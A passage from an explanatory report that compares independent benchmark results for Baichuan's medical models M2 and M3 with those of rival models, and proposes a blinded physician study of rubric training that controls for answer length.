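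M3 does well on examinations compared with a model from another company. *Sage-Med* (2026), a report on a rival medical model, compares M3 with DeepSeek-V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters. M3 leads on 7 of 11 measures, including Medbullets, a set of exam-style questions on which it scores 89% to DeepSeek's 71%. DeepSeek leads on the other four, including DiagnosisArena and two collections of rare-disease cases.

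Baichuan's strongest claim for M3 is that it questions patients well, and independent testers have hardly tested this. ClinConsensus and LiveMedBench both score a single reply. Medmarks includes two multi-turn tests, but its headline results do not report them separately.

### M2 against models of its own size

Baichuan's HealthBench table ranks M2 above gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model. Warner and colleagues find that gpt-oss-120b, at its highest reasoning setting, does better than M2 on both open-ended and verifiable tasks. On open-ended tasks, gpt-oss-120b's win rate is 55.1 and M2's is 47.6.

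M2's advantage over general models of similar size again depends on the type of test. It beats Qwen3-30B by 47.6 to 41.3 on open-ended tasks but trails it by less than a point on verifiable ones. In *SafeMed-R1* (2026), another report on a rival model, M2 scores 77.6% and Qwen3-32B scores 77.7% on a set of mostly Chinese medical examinations. In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), M2 averages 60.6, while QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model, averages 62.4. Qwen2.5-14B, which belongs to the family M2 was built on and is less than half M2's size, averages 60.4.

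M2's safety results are mixed too. On Med-Safety-Bench, where lower is safer, *SafeMed-R1* reports 1.15 for M2 and 1.33 for Qwen3-32B. On a second safety test, where higher is better, M2 scores 61.3 and Qwen3-32B 65.3. Their medical ethics scores differ by less than a point. These figures do not suggest that medical training made M2 generally safer or more dangerous.

Third-party results can also contain mistakes. The text of *Medmarks* gives AntAngelMed, a medical model of about 100 billion parameters, a win rate 3.5 points above its base model's, but a table in the same paper shows a gap of 0.2 points. Independent testers also tend to choose models that attract attention. The small models from the InfiMed-ORBIT and ClinAlign projects appear to have had no independent evaluation, although their training is much easier to study.

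### The comparison nobody seems to have made

There appears to be no published study in which blinded physicians compared a medical model's answers from before and after rubric training. In their reviews, Baichuan and OpenAI compared their models with other models or with doctors.

The study would need two versions of one model, saved just before and just after the rubric stage. Training runs vary, so several runs would be better than one.

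Accounting for answer length takes two comparisons. In the first, physicians read the answers as written, including any padding, so they judge what a patient would receive. In the second, both versions must write to the same length, so physicians can tell whether the content has improved. A model that wins only the first comparison may just be writing more. If it wins only the second, it may have learned useful medicine that is hard to find among the padding in its usual answers.

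The reviewers should not know which version wrote which answer, and both answers should use the same formatting so that style does not reveal the trained model. They should also rate possible harm separately from overall preference, because a physician might prefer a thorough answer that contains one dangerous dose. Each answer would need at least three reviewers, since Farrow and colleagues' reviewers often disagreed about whether an error mattered.

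The study would not need to be large. Each comparison would need about 200 pairs with a clear winner to have an 80% chance of detecting a 60–40 preference. If three physicians each spent ten minutes on every pair, the two comparisons would take 200 hours. At the hourly cost of the physicians who edited ClinAlign's rubrics, that would come to about $5,000.
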